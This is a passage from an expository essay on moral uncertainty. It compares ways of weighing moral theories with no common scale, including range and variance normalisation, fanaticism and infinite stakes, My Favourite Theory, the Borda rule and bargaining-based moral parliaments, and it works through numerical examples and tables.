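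Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the range rule because of another case. Sophie has a credence of 1 per cent in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism on which value ranges only from that of ten billion lives of agony to that of ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the range rule, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as going from the best possible world to the worst is on the utilitarian one. The rule therefore implies that she should tell the truth, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001 per cent.

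Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define equal influence by starting from a theory that values all options equally and so has no influence on any decision. They measure another theory's influence by the distance from its values to the nearest set of uniform values. With four outcomes, a theory's values form a point in four-dimensional space. For theory A, the nearest uniform point is (25, 25, 25, 25), and the straight-line distance to it is √7500, or about 86.6, which is twice A's standard deviation. The distance is twice the standard deviation for every theory when there are four equally weighted outcomes, so giving all theories the same distance is the same as giving them the same variance.

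This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. One could also add up the differences in each dimension, as when walking along a grid of streets, or take only the largest difference. The grid distance leads to a rule that equalises the average distance from the median, and the largest difference leads back to the range rule. In the example, each of the three measures gives a different answer.

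| Distance from uniform values | A | B | o1–o4 gap ÷ distance, A | o1–o4 gap ÷ distance, B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of differences | 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | o4 |
| Straight line | 86.6 | 2.24 | 1.15 | 1.34 | o1 |
| Largest difference | 50 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | tie |

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that only straight-line distance treats every direction in the space equally, but concede that this does not make it obviously the right measure. They add an argument from voting power, which is the chance that one more vote decides an election. Suppose we know nothing about how a planner will divide her credence, and we then give one theory a tiny amount more. The extra credence shifts her comparison of two options in proportion to the gap between them on that theory, so the chance that it changes her decision is also proportional to the gap. If her decision does change, it improves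 by the size of the gap, judged by that theory. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the square of the gap, and the average squared gap between two options is twice the variance.

If we count only the chance of changing the decision, we should equalise the average gap rather than its square. The gaps between o1 and o4 are then 2.67 on A and 2.4 on B, so we choose o4. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to count the size of the improvement as well. They tentatively prefer variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. But the voting argument measures each theory's improvement in units that the rule creates. That is reasonable if the units are meant to share out influence, but the argument can't show that a unit of value on one theory is worth a unit on another.

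### Options that nobody would choose

Lockhart's rule rescales the theories for every decision, using only the available options. If there are just two options, every theory that distinguishes between them has a gap of 1, and the planner chooses the option favoured by the theories with more total credence. Under this rule, she should lie in the truth-or-lie case, because she has a credence of 2/3 in utilitarianism. Baker objects to normalisation because it makes no difference that the lie is a serious wrong on the Kantian theory and a trivial benefit on the utilitarian one.

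Now suppose she could also get out of the conversation by setting fire to the house, which scores −210 on the Kantian theory and −998 on the utilitarian one.

| Option | Kantian, rescaled | Utilitarian, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Lie | 0.5 | 1 | 0.833 |
| Set fire to the house | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should now tell the truth. Nobody would recommend the fire, but its presence makes the utilitarian benefit of lying look tiny.

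Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every rule of this kind can also lead to a cycle. Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.4 ranks three options Z, Y, X from best to worst. Two other theories, each with a credence of 0.3, rank them X, Z, Y and Y, X, Z. In pairwise choices, Y beats X by 0.7 to 0.3, Z beats Y by the same margin, and X beats Z by 0.6 to 0.4.

They would avoid this by rescaling each theory only once, over all the sets of options that the decision-maker might face. A lie can then be a large matter on one theory and a small one on another. The difficulty is that she would need to know roughly where an option falls among all possible options, and she will usually have no idea. They reply that they are saying what makes a choice correct, and that a usable procedure is a separate question. (A single scale does not remove every problem with sequences of choices: Gustafsson, in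 *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse on every theory the planner finds credible.)

MacAskill and colleagues make the opposite choice in their book, which appeared in the same year as the article and shares two authors with it. They tentatively prefer to rescale within each decision, partly because they think this copes better with theories that leave some options incomparable, and partly because people can actually do it. They doubt that someone with cyclical preferences of this sort is open to exploitation. They also say that the changing scales do not contradict one another, since the rule is only a way to reach a decision when theories have no true common scale. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it is harder to accept that having the option of arson gives someone a reason to be honest.

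### How much weight does each outcome get?

A single scale for all decisions still depends on how one counts the outcomes. Suppose that o1, o2 and o3 each come in three versions that differ only in the colour of a flag. If each of the ten resulting outcomes has the same weight, o1, o2 and o3 each have a total weight of 0.3, and o4 has a weight of 0.1. The standard deviations become 30 for A and about 0.98 for B.

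| Weights on o1 to o4 | Gap on A | Gap on B | Variance rule's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.31 | 2.68 | o1 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.06 | o4 |

The choice has changed because of some flags. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the weights should come from a measure over the possibilities, a function that gives each one a size. If someone divides an outcome into three versions, their sizes add up to the original size, so the variance stays the same. The flags then no longer affect the choice, but the planner still has to decide whether the four outcomes were equal in size to begin with. If the first three outcomes have equal weights, the two theories tie when o4 has a weight of 2/15, or about 13 per cent. The variance rule favours o4 below that weight and o1 above it.

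Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take the sizes from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities she would give to different options before learning anything about the world. They don't use her current probabilities because the scale would then shift as she learned more or made further choices. They leave open whether a prior is just a fact about her psychology or there are standards for a correct one. If it is just a fact about her psychology, two planners with the same evidence and the same credences in A and B could get opposite advice without either being mistaken.

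Here the prior sets the size of the unit. The player in the money puzzle also needed a prior, but hers was about how much money the envelopes might contain, and a dollar was worth the same whatever she believed.

Rare outcomes can have a large effect on that unit, because the variance squares distances. Suppose that Sophie's family has four members, so that lying saves four lives, and that the absolutist theory forbids half of all options by weight. The gap between a permitted and a forbidden option is then two standard deviations, the smallest it can be. With her credence of 1 per cent in that theory, she should lie if 0.99 × 4/σ is greater than 0.01 × 2, that is, if the utilitarian standard deviation σ is below 198 lives. Options that create ten billion happy lives or ten billion lives of agony would push σ above that unless their combined weight were less than roughly one in 2.5 million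 billion. If their combined weight were one in a million, σ would be about ten million lives, and she should tell the truth unless her credence in the absolutist theory were below about one in five million. So the variance rule improves on the range rule in her case, but it may still require her to give up her family. It equalises the theories' influence over all the choices she might face, and a theory whose values spread very widely can have little influence over ordinary choices.

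Variance has an advantage with theories that have no best or worst outcome, such as the total view, since one can always add another happy person. The range rule has no range to divide by, but the variance can still be finite if extreme values are rare enough. It can also be infinite. Suppose a theory assigns the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with weights of 2/3, 2/9, 2/27, 2/81 and so on. The mean is 2, but each term in the sum of squares is 4/3 times the one before, so the variance is infinite and the variance rule has no finite number to divide by.

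### Equal influence and real stakes

Tomasik's essay on Reducing Suffering applies the zero-one rule to the two elephants and the human. If the worst case is that all three suffer and the best is that none do, sparing the elephants achieves two thirds of the possible improvement if animals count equally and one third if neurons count. Sparing the human achieves one third and two thirds, respectively. Both options therefore average one half. They tied at a multiplier of 2 for the same reason, because that multiplier also made the total at stake equal on both views.

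He finds the rule less attractive when one of the theories is egoism. Suppose someone is unsure whether only her own welfare matters or the welfare of every animal on Earth. If both theories have a range of 1, she can move her own welfare up its range far more easily than the whole world's. For example, a holiday might raise her welfare by a hundredth of its range, while donating the money would raise the world's by a billionth. Even if her credence in egoism is only one in a million, the holiday scores about ten times as much as the donation.

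The result depends on what counts as her best possible life. Tomasik asks whether it should be limited to her present brain, or include a rewired and much larger one that lasts forever. If it includes the larger brain, a holiday covers much less of the range. He doesn't think the argument is a reason to favour egoism, and he doesn't accept the zero-one rule as a general method. The bias may be weaker if the scale covers only the options open to her. She can change the world's welfare only slightly, so her donation takes up more of that smaller range. This is a reason to normalise over options, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do, rather than over everything that could happen.

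A rule that gives each theory a fair share of influence may still misrepresent what the theories imply. MacAskill and colleagues compare a version of utilitarianism that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures.

| Outcome | Only humans count | All sentient creatures count |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody exists | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 |

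These figures give the humans the same value on both theories, which seems natural if the theories disagree only about animals. The range rule makes the humans worth five times as much on the first theory as on the second, and the variance rule, with equal weights on the three outcomes, makes them worth about 4.6 times as much. Under either rule, a planner who came to believe that animals matter would have to conclude that humans matter less than she had thought.

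In another of the book's cases, Meursault gradually loses his moral beliefs. He stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. One would expect less to be at stake for him at each step. But if the rule correctly compared his successive views, everything he still valued would become more important each time, until he valued nothing and the total at stake suddenly fell to zero.

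MacAskill and colleagues conclude that variance is a reasonable way to decide between theories that have no true common scale, but not a way to discover one. They argue that a theory, unlike a person, cannot be treated unfairly. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the principle of an equal say bears on how theories really compare. They suggest that a planner might use variance even when she knows the true comparison, to stop a theory with very high stakes from dominating her decisions. This use has a different aim and needs its own defence, because she would be deliberately ignoring something she knows.

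### Learning that the universe is larger

In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill object to any rule based on the best or worst future that humanity could bring about. They consider a planner who is unsure whether value is bounded, so that the total cannot exceed some limit however large the world, or unbounded, so that it can keep growing with the number of good lives.

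Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On an unbounded view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better, while on a bounded view whose limit was already within reach, it stayed about as good as before. A planner using the range or best-to-zero rule would therefore have to divide all of the unbounded view's values by a billion or more. When she next chose between two projects of known size, such as saving one group of people or another, that view would have less than a billionth of its former weight. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd, because the discovery has no bearing on either project. The worst-to-zero rule has the same fault if the disvalue of the worst future also grows with the size of the universe.

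They find variance more plausible, and they define it over a fixed prior distribution of outcomes, which answers the objection. If the planner instead updated her distribution after hearing from the astronomers, and every outcome became a billion times larger on the unbounded view, that view's standard deviation would rise and its weight would fall by the same factor.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that when theories are rescaled by variance, the difference between extinction and the best feasible future is larger on an unbounded view than on either of the bounded views they consider. They get the same ordering when they match the views through the judgments the views share. So, if anything, unbounded views should have more influence over choices between futures that are all better than extinction. They present this as tentative.

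Theory A helps to explain their result about unbounded views. An unbounded view resembles Theory A because, on that view, nearly all futures are close to worthless compared with the best one. Under the variance rule, Theory A had the larger gap only when its one valuable outcome was rare enough. The result about unbounded views similarly depends on a prior in which near-best futures are rare.

In a footnote, Moorhouse and MacAskill mention an argument in the other direction. A planner who knew nothing about the actual world would have to allow for worlds in which far more value is possible than in ours, perhaps without limit. Unbounded views would be best served by having most of their influence in those worlds, and so should have very little in this one. Suppose that before the astronomers' discovery her prior gave a 1 per cent chance to a universe a billion times larger, in which the unbounded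 view's values spread a billion times as widely around the same mean. That possibility would multiply the view's standard deviation by about a hundred million. The discovery would not change the scale, but the unbounded view would already have lost nearly all its weight in choices of ordinary size.

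## Will the theory with the highest stakes take over?

Normalisation can leave an unbounded theory with almost no weight in everyday choices. With a true common scale, the risk is instead that one theory outweighs all the others. Suppose a planner with such a scale has 99 per cent credence in a modest theory that favours her first option by 1 unit, and 1 per cent credence in a high-stakes theory that favours her second option by 1,000,000 units. The modest theory contributes 0.99 to the comparison and the high-stakes theory contributes 10,000. If she maximises expected choiceworthiness, she has to follow the high-stakes theory unless her credence in it is below about one in a million.

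Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of enormous value, or a barely credible theory with enormous stakes, decides a choice. The standard example involving uncertainty about facts is Pascal's Mugging. A stranger promises to create an astronomical amount of good in return for your wallet. If you maximise expected value, a large enough promise outweighs any doubt about whether he can keep it.

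Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, describes fanaticism and sensitivity to stakes as two aspects of the same thing. Giving up meat because of a small credence in animal rights is like wearing a seat belt without expecting to crash. This reasoning is a large part of the appeal of averaging across theories, and fanaticism applies it to larger stakes.

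### Infinite stakes

The averaging rule can rank options when the stakes are finite, but it may be unable to when they are infinite. Doug can save ten lives by telling a slightly harmful lie, but he has a little credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is infinitely bad. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then minus infinity, so it seems he should let the ten people die. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that a real person in Doug's position should also have some credence in a theory on which letting them die is infinitely bad. For any option, he should have some credence that it is infinitely right and some that it is infinitely wrong. Infinity minus infinity is undefined, so the rule can't rank any of his options.

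One repair is to subtract each option's chance of infinite bad from its chance of infinite good, then choose the option with the highest result. Baker rejects this because the rule ignores finite amounts of good and bad. It would rank a near-certainty of enormous suffering, with a minuscule net chance of infinite good, above a guarantee of an astronomical but finite amount of good. Another repair uses surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey more of the rules of ordinary arithmetic. If ω is one of these, half of ω is less than ω, and ω − ω is 0. The planner can then compare her options again, but a trillionth of ω is still greater than any finite number, so a theory with infinite stakes outweighs any theory with finite stakes, even if she hardly believes it.

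MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Doug could match the theories on how bad the lie is, rather than on how good it is to save a life. The rescue is then infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on the absolutist theory. Doug doesn't have to be sure that this match is right. If he gives it some credence, he in effect has some credence in a second version of utilitarianism, with stakes as high as the absolutist's. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that he should lie if his credence in that version is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. (The values they first give for Doug's case would make it 1/999.) This produces the intuitive answer, but for a strange reason. Doug may have nearly all his credence in ordinary utilitarianism, yet that credence doesn't affect the result, which depends only on the ratio of his credences in the two theories with infinite stakes.

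### Can decision theory supply a solution?

MacAskill and colleagues mainly reply that the problem also arises under factual uncertainty. A person with no moral doubts still has to decide what to do about the possibility of an infinitely good heaven that admits only churchgoers. They don't think anyone has a wholly satisfactory solution, but they expect the best one for factual uncertainty to be the best for moral uncertainty too. Baker examines the leading proposed solutions and argues that they don't transfer so easily.

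The simplest way to stop the theory with the highest stakes from taking over is to put an upper and a lower limit on every theory's value function. But some credible theories, such as the total view, have no such limits. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who argues that the welfare of one more orphan matters just as much as the welfare of the orphans already counted. Proposing a bounded rival to the total view doesn't solve the problem, because it returns if the planner has even a little credence in the unbounded theory. Baker also argues that we can't be certain rational preferences have a limit, since it seems perfectly rational to value each extra happy day as much as the last. Baker is replying to the objection that moral theories must be bounded because they are claims about which preferences to have, and rational people can't have unbounded preferences.

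Another approach is to be averse to risk. In Lara Buchak's theory, a cautious person adjusts the probabilities, for example by squaring them. A credence of one in 100,000 in a moral theory then counts as one in ten billion, but stakes 100,000 times higher would offset this. If the adjustment instead reduces small probabilities to zero, a penny with a tiny chance of doom is as good as a free penny.

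The more conventional way to represent caution is to convert choiceworthiness into a utility that levels off. Baker uses the function U(x) = 100 tanh(x/100), which is close to x for small values and never exceeds 100. In his example, the agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory and 0.00001 in a fanatical one.

| | Moderate theory | Fanatical theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate option, choiceworthiness | 10 | 5 | about 10 |
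| Fanatical option, choiceworthiness | 5 | 1,000,000 | about 15 |
| Moderate option, utility | 9.97 | 5 | about 9.97 |
| Fanatical option, utility | 5 | 100 | about 5 |

The conversion gives the sensible answer here, but it hides differences that ought to matter. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.49 in a theory on which one option is better by 100,000, and 0.51 in a theory on which the other is better by 10,000. If each gap is weighted by its credence, the first option wins by 49,000 to 5,100. After the conversion, both gaps are about 100, and the second option wins by about 51 to 49.

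Baker also argues that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should be unsure whether this much caution is appropriate. If she has some credence in both the risk-neutral rule and the cautious one, she needs a way to weigh the two rules. As the fanatical theory's stakes grow, the fanatical option's score rises under the risk-neutral rule but hardly changes under the cautious one. If she averaged the scores, fanaticism would return. She would also be averaging units of choiceworthiness with units of utility, so the problem of the truth-or-lie case would arise again between rules of choice. Baker mentions that one way out is to say people should follow the true decision theory whether or not they believe it. But anyone who says this has to explain why the same isn't true of moral theories.

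The third candidate allows people to ignore possibilities they know to be false, even if they give them a credence slightly above zero. Most of us know that the mugger is lying. Baker doubts that we know every high-stakes moral theory to be false, including absolutism and longtermism, the view that many present choices matter enormously because of their effects on the far future. He also uses MacAskill and colleagues' claim that multiplying a theory's value function by any positive number produces a distinct theory. If we multiply the stakes of a plausible theory by a trillion, the new theory gives the same verdicts for the same reasons and is just as simple, so the usual objections to moral theories apply equally to both. By contrast, we have plenty of evidence that strangers like the mugger lack godlike powers.

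This is a serious obstacle to borrowing a solution from decision theory, at least for those who accept that multiplied theories are real rivals. Baker's other argument is weaker. It relies on the idea that knowledge requires a margin for error. Someone who dismisses a theory because its stakes just reach the level she calls fanatical could easily have dismissed one just below that level, so her judgment is too unreliable to be knowledge. But she might still know that theories whose stakes are far above that level are false.

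Finally, a planner could normalise the theories even if they have a common scale. Baker objects that this ignores real differences in stakes. In another of his cases, someone has equal credence in Singer's view of our duties to the poor and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion that teaches people to take it easy. It seems she should devote much more of her time and money to charity than to bowling, but normalisation gives the two views equal influence on her choices.

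Rescaling each theory only once, over all decisions, partly answers this objection. But the planner still can't take into account that nothing matters very much to a Dudeist.

Makins proposes a different change, in which the agent asks how much she would want an option if a theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it. Her desires all belong to one person, so they share a scale, and they don't have to grow in proportion to the theory's stakes. A theory can therefore influence her without taking over. But she avoids fanaticism only if she would care less about morality than the theory requires. Makins accepts this because he is describing how to pursue one's own aims rationally, which doesn't require any particular level of moral commitment. The problem therefore remains for a planner who wants to do whatever is right.

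### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Perhaps fanaticism is not a mistake. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 0.999 probability of ten years, and when she accepts, he offers a 0.999² probability of 100 years. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1 per cent, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 trades, her chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹.

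There are only three ways to respond. The first is to accept a *reckless* theory, on which it is better to give up any sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain. The second is to accept a *timid* theory, on which at some point no increase in the payoff makes up for a tiny loss of probability. The third is to deny that betterness is transitive, so that each ticket can be better than the one before it even though the last is not better than the first.

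Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity has odd results, though it may sound like the reasonable choice. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and that on some timid theory this is at least as good as a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number. Suppose we then change the raffle so that 99 per cent of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1 per cent save 999. This looks like a great improvement. After 1,000 such changes, each multiplying the usual prize by ten and saving one fewer life in the rare bad win, the raffle has a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. On the timid theory, this is no better than the original raffle, so at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

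A timid theory can also make our choices depend on places we can't affect. In another of their cases, a planner can choose either a tiny probability of creating some lives in our galaxy, or a trillion times that probability of creating a trillion times as many. On a timid theory, the second option might not be better, because of lives that may exist in a distant galaxy whatever she does.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* concludes from arguments like these that fanaticism is the least bad option. His main example is a choice between spending $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, and spending it on research into computing with an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson's intuition favours the nets, but he distrusts it because people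 reason badly about small probabilities. For example, subjects in one experiment would not pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. That is a good reason not to ignore a 1 per cent chance, but it is weak evidence about how to treat a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

He argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must let her rankings depend on remote events, including what happened in ancient Egypt, and must often refuse to rank gambles in the way she already knows she would if she learned more. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines the last of these arguments together with the one about distant galaxies. The two St. Petersburg envelopes give a reason to be careful with the last argument. Their values are unbounded, and a player who ranked them in advance by what she will want after looking would have to prefer each to the other.

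Still, every view that avoids fanaticism has serious problems. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) grants that the intuitions against fanaticism are very appealing but argues that no view can satisfy them in full generality. Someone who averages across theories may also be unable to avoid fanaticism. According to Beckstead and Thomas, an agent who applies expected utility theory to her moral uncertainty must be reckless if she has any credence in a reckless theory. Baker thinks she would then have to make research into high-stakes theories a top priority, which would eventually lead her into comparative religion and mysticism.

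She could also give up the calculation. The blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge* (2024), a response to Beckstead and Thomas, points out that people have managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can rationally set it aside when it leads to paradox. But a planner who otherwise relies on it has to decide how large the values must be before she sets it aside, and that threshold may depend on which theory's scale she uses.

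### No theory has the highest stakes

Even a planner who accepts fanaticism may not get definite advice, because there may be no theory with higher stakes than all the others. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a series of views on which the best use of resources produces 10, 1,000, 100,000 or ten billion times as much value as the average of the bottom 90 per cent of uses.

Suppose a planner gives typical uses the same value on every view. The 1,000-fold view then contributes more to the expected value of the best use than the 10-fold view does, unless she thinks it more than 100 times less likely. But the 100,000-fold view outweighs the 1,000-fold view in the same way, and a still more extreme view outweighs that one. The paper argues that, given how little anyone knows about this, it would be irrational to be 100 times more confident in each view than in the next. Suppose she is ten times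 more confident, and each view raises the ratio by a factor of 100:

| Best use relative to typical use | Credence | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 90 |
| 100,000 | 0.009 | 900 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.0009 | 9,000 |
| … | … | … |

Although the credences add up to 1, the contributions grow without limit. Broome's envelopes have the same structure, since the sums in them grow faster than their probabilities shrink. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares the result to the St. Petersburg game and concludes that this way of comparing theories gives too much weight to views on which the best outcomes are extremely good.

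The truth-or-lie case can break down in the same way. Suppose the agent thinks each of her theories comes in versions with stakes 2, 4, 8, and so on, times those in Baker's table. She gives half her credence in each theory to the first version, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on. Because the stakes double each time her credence halves, every Kantian version contributes the same amount in favour of telling the truth, (1/3) × 110 = 36⅔. Every utilitarian version contributes ⅔ in favour of lying. Each theory has infinitely many versions, so the total depends on how she groups their contributions.

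| Grouping | Net result of each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Kantian version with 1 utilitarian version | 36 for the truth | infinitely in favour of the truth |
| 1 Kantian version with 55 utilitarian versions | 0 | a tie |
| 1 Kantian version with 56 utilitarian versions | ⅔ for lying | infinitely in favour of lying |

The agent has a common scale and credences that add up to 1, which are what the player needed to solve the ordinary money puzzle. But that solution also assumed finite averages, and the agent's are infinite, so the averaging rule gives her no answer even though every theory she considers has finite stakes. With the envelopes, we could still conclude that swapping was pointless because the two players were in the same position, but lying and telling the truth are not symmetric in this way.

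A planner can stop the regress by using the range or best-to-zero rule, which makes the best outcome equally good on every theory. But the weights of her theories would then depend on the size of the universe. *Beyond Existential Risk* applies the regress to the variance rule too, though that rule limits it. If the best outcome has a weight of *q* in her prior, it can be at most √((1 − *q*)/*q*) standard deviations above the mean on any theory, which is about 1,000 if *q* is one in a million. The regress can continue only if the best outcomes on more extreme theories have ever smaller weights in her prior.

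Physics also limits the value of the best outcome within a single theory, because a given amount of matter and energy can support only so much computation. But it doesn't limit how much theories can disagree about how much better that outcome is than a typical one, and the planner is unsure which theory is right. If she stops the series in the table after ten views, the average is finite, but the tenth view accounts for 90 per cent of it. Adding an eleventh would multiply the average by ten, although her credence in that view would be less than one in ten billion.

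## Can a planner decide without comparing the theories?

A planner could try to avoid fanaticism and infinite averages by using a method that doesn't compare units of value across theories.

### Following a favourite

The simplest method of this kind is My Favourite Theory, on which people follow whichever theory they find most credible. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014), in *In defence of my favourite theory*, argued that it gives consistent advice over time and needs no comparisons of value between theories. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply it to the example of Kira, who is choosing her dinner. She divides her credence between three forms of utilitarianism, which differ over whose welfare counts, and a view that forbids eating pork.

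| Is it permissible? | Only humans count (40%) | Vertebrates count (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) | Total credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | yes | no | no | no | 40% |
| Linguine with clams | no | yes | no | yes | 50% |
| Lentil curry | no | no | yes | yes | 30% |

Under My Favourite Theory, Kira should have the pork pie, although she thinks it 60 per cent likely that this is wrong. The result also depends on how people count theories. Someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions, and 10 per cent in egoism would have to act as an egoist. Gustafsson suggests counting two versions as one theory if this person is certain she will never face a choice on which they disagree. That doesn't help if the ten versions disagree about even one choice she might face.

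Under My Favourite Option, Kira should choose whatever is most likely to be permissible, which here is the linguine however she counts theories. But both methods ignore the stakes. Neither can recommend that Susan, the doctor with one vial, split it between her two patients, because she is certain that splitting is not the best option. In the truth-or-lie case, both recommend lying because utilitarianism has a credence of 2/3. They would still recommend it if the utilitarian numbers were multiplied by 1,000, but also if lying were far more seriously wrong on the Kantian theory.

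The Borda rule, from voting theory, uses each theory's whole ranking. An option gains a point for every option ranked below it and loses one for every option ranked above it, and the planner averages these scores across theories, weighted by credence. *Ordinal Theories and the Social Choice Analogy*, a chapter of the book by MacAskill and colleagues, defends the rule for theories that only rank options. Kira should again have the linguine. If the theory that counts all animals ranks the pie last, the linguine scores 0.8 and each of the other options scores −0.4.

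The Borda rule in effect measures the gap between two options by how many other options a theory ranks between them. Suppose the agent in the truth-or-lie case could also change the subject clumsily or walk out of the room. The Kantian theory ranks both of these between telling the truth and lying, while the utilitarian theory ranks them last. Telling the truth now scores 1⅔ and lying scores 1, so under the rule she should tell the truth, whereas with only the original two options she should have lied.

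### Sharing the budget

If the choice is about money, the planner can give each theory a share in proportion to the planner's credence in it. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe Jane, who is giving away her fortune. Suppose she has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar does five times as much good spent on deworming as on local soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. Under proportional division, she gives 60 per cent to deworming and 40 per cent to soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues find this intuitive and say some large philanthropists already work roughly this way.

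Maximising expected choiceworthiness almost never leads to such a split. If Jane's theories share a scale and she spends *d* per cent on deworming, the average is 260 + 0.8*d*, so she should spend everything on deworming. If she multiplies the second theory's values by more than 1.5, she should spend everything on soup kitchens. The proportional split is 60 to 40 in either case.

Splitting the money works badly when its two uses cancel out. In another case, Jane is torn equally between the total view and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people seriously harms them.

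| Use of the whole fortune | Total view | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility programme | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception programme | −10 | 10 |
| Half to each | 0 | 0 |
| Malaria nets | 3 | 3 |

Two people who held these views would agree to buy nets. The moral parliament, which Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006 and developed with Toby Ord, applies this idea to one person who is unsure which theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and she does whatever the delegates would decide after bargaining and voting.

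The delegates' decision depends on the voting rule. Under simple majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51 per cent of the seats could win every vote and would have no reason to bargain. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Delegates for a theory with few seats then always have something to trade.

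### What a bargain needs

To predict the deal, we need a theory of bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use a formula based on the work of the mathematician John Nash. It requires a fallback, which is what happens if the delegates fail to agree. For theories A and B, with credences *p* and 1 − *p*, the planner picks the option with the highest value of

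(V_A(option) − V_A(fallback))ᵖ × (V_B(option) − V_B(fallback))¹⁻ᵖ.

Only options that are at least as good as the fallback on both theories are eligible.

Suppose the delegates are dividing a budget. Giving a share *x* to A's cause and the rest to B's is worth *x* on theory A and 1 − *x* on theory B, and the fallback is worth 0 on both. The product is then *x*ᵖ(1 − *x*)¹⁻ᵖ, which is highest when *p*/*x* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *x*), so *x* = *p*. With a credence of 0.6 in theory A, A's cause gets 60 per cent of the budget. Multiplying all of A's values by 1,000 makes the product about 63 times larger for every *x*, so the best division stays the same. Adding a constant to A's values doesn't change the division either, because it raises the option and the fallback equally.

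Suppose that if talks fail, A's cause gets a fifth of the budget and the rest is lost. The planner then maximises (*x* − 0.2)^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4, and A's share rises to 0.68. In general, each side gets its fallback plus a share of the surplus proportional to its credence.

| A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus to divide | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.68 |
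| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 |

Every row uses the same credences and theories. The planner no longer has to choose a multiplier, but her result now depends on the fallback.

When two companies negotiate, there is usually a fact about what happens if they walk away. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no such fact for them. The fallback could be the worst available result according to each theory, a lottery that selects each theory's preferred option with probability equal to the planner's credence in that theory, or doing nothing.

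The first of these can give strange results. In one of their cases, Abdullah is choosing between grant applications and is unsure whether all sentient creatures count or only humans do. Suppose he gives the two views equal credence.

| Application | All creatures count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
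| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

Without the migraine application, the fallback is worth 10 on the first theory and 0 on the second, and the best bargain is to eradicate the disease. Adding the migraine research lowers the fallback's value on the first theory to −50, and the best bargain becomes the cash. Nobody would fund the research, but including it weakens the bargaining position of the delegate who cares about rats. Abdullah can avoid this by ignoring any option that is worse than another on at least one theory and better on neither, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count that as a reason to set the fallback in this way.

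Kaczmarek and colleagues set the fallback at the proportional split, as if each delegate owned a share of the budget. They leave out the exponents because the credences have already determined the shares. In Jane's second case the fallback is worth 0 on both theories, and buying nets gives the highest product, 3 × 3. An application like the migraine research can't affect this fallback. But its rationale is the analogy with property, so someone who rejects that analogy has no reason to accept the fallback.

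### When the options are indivisible

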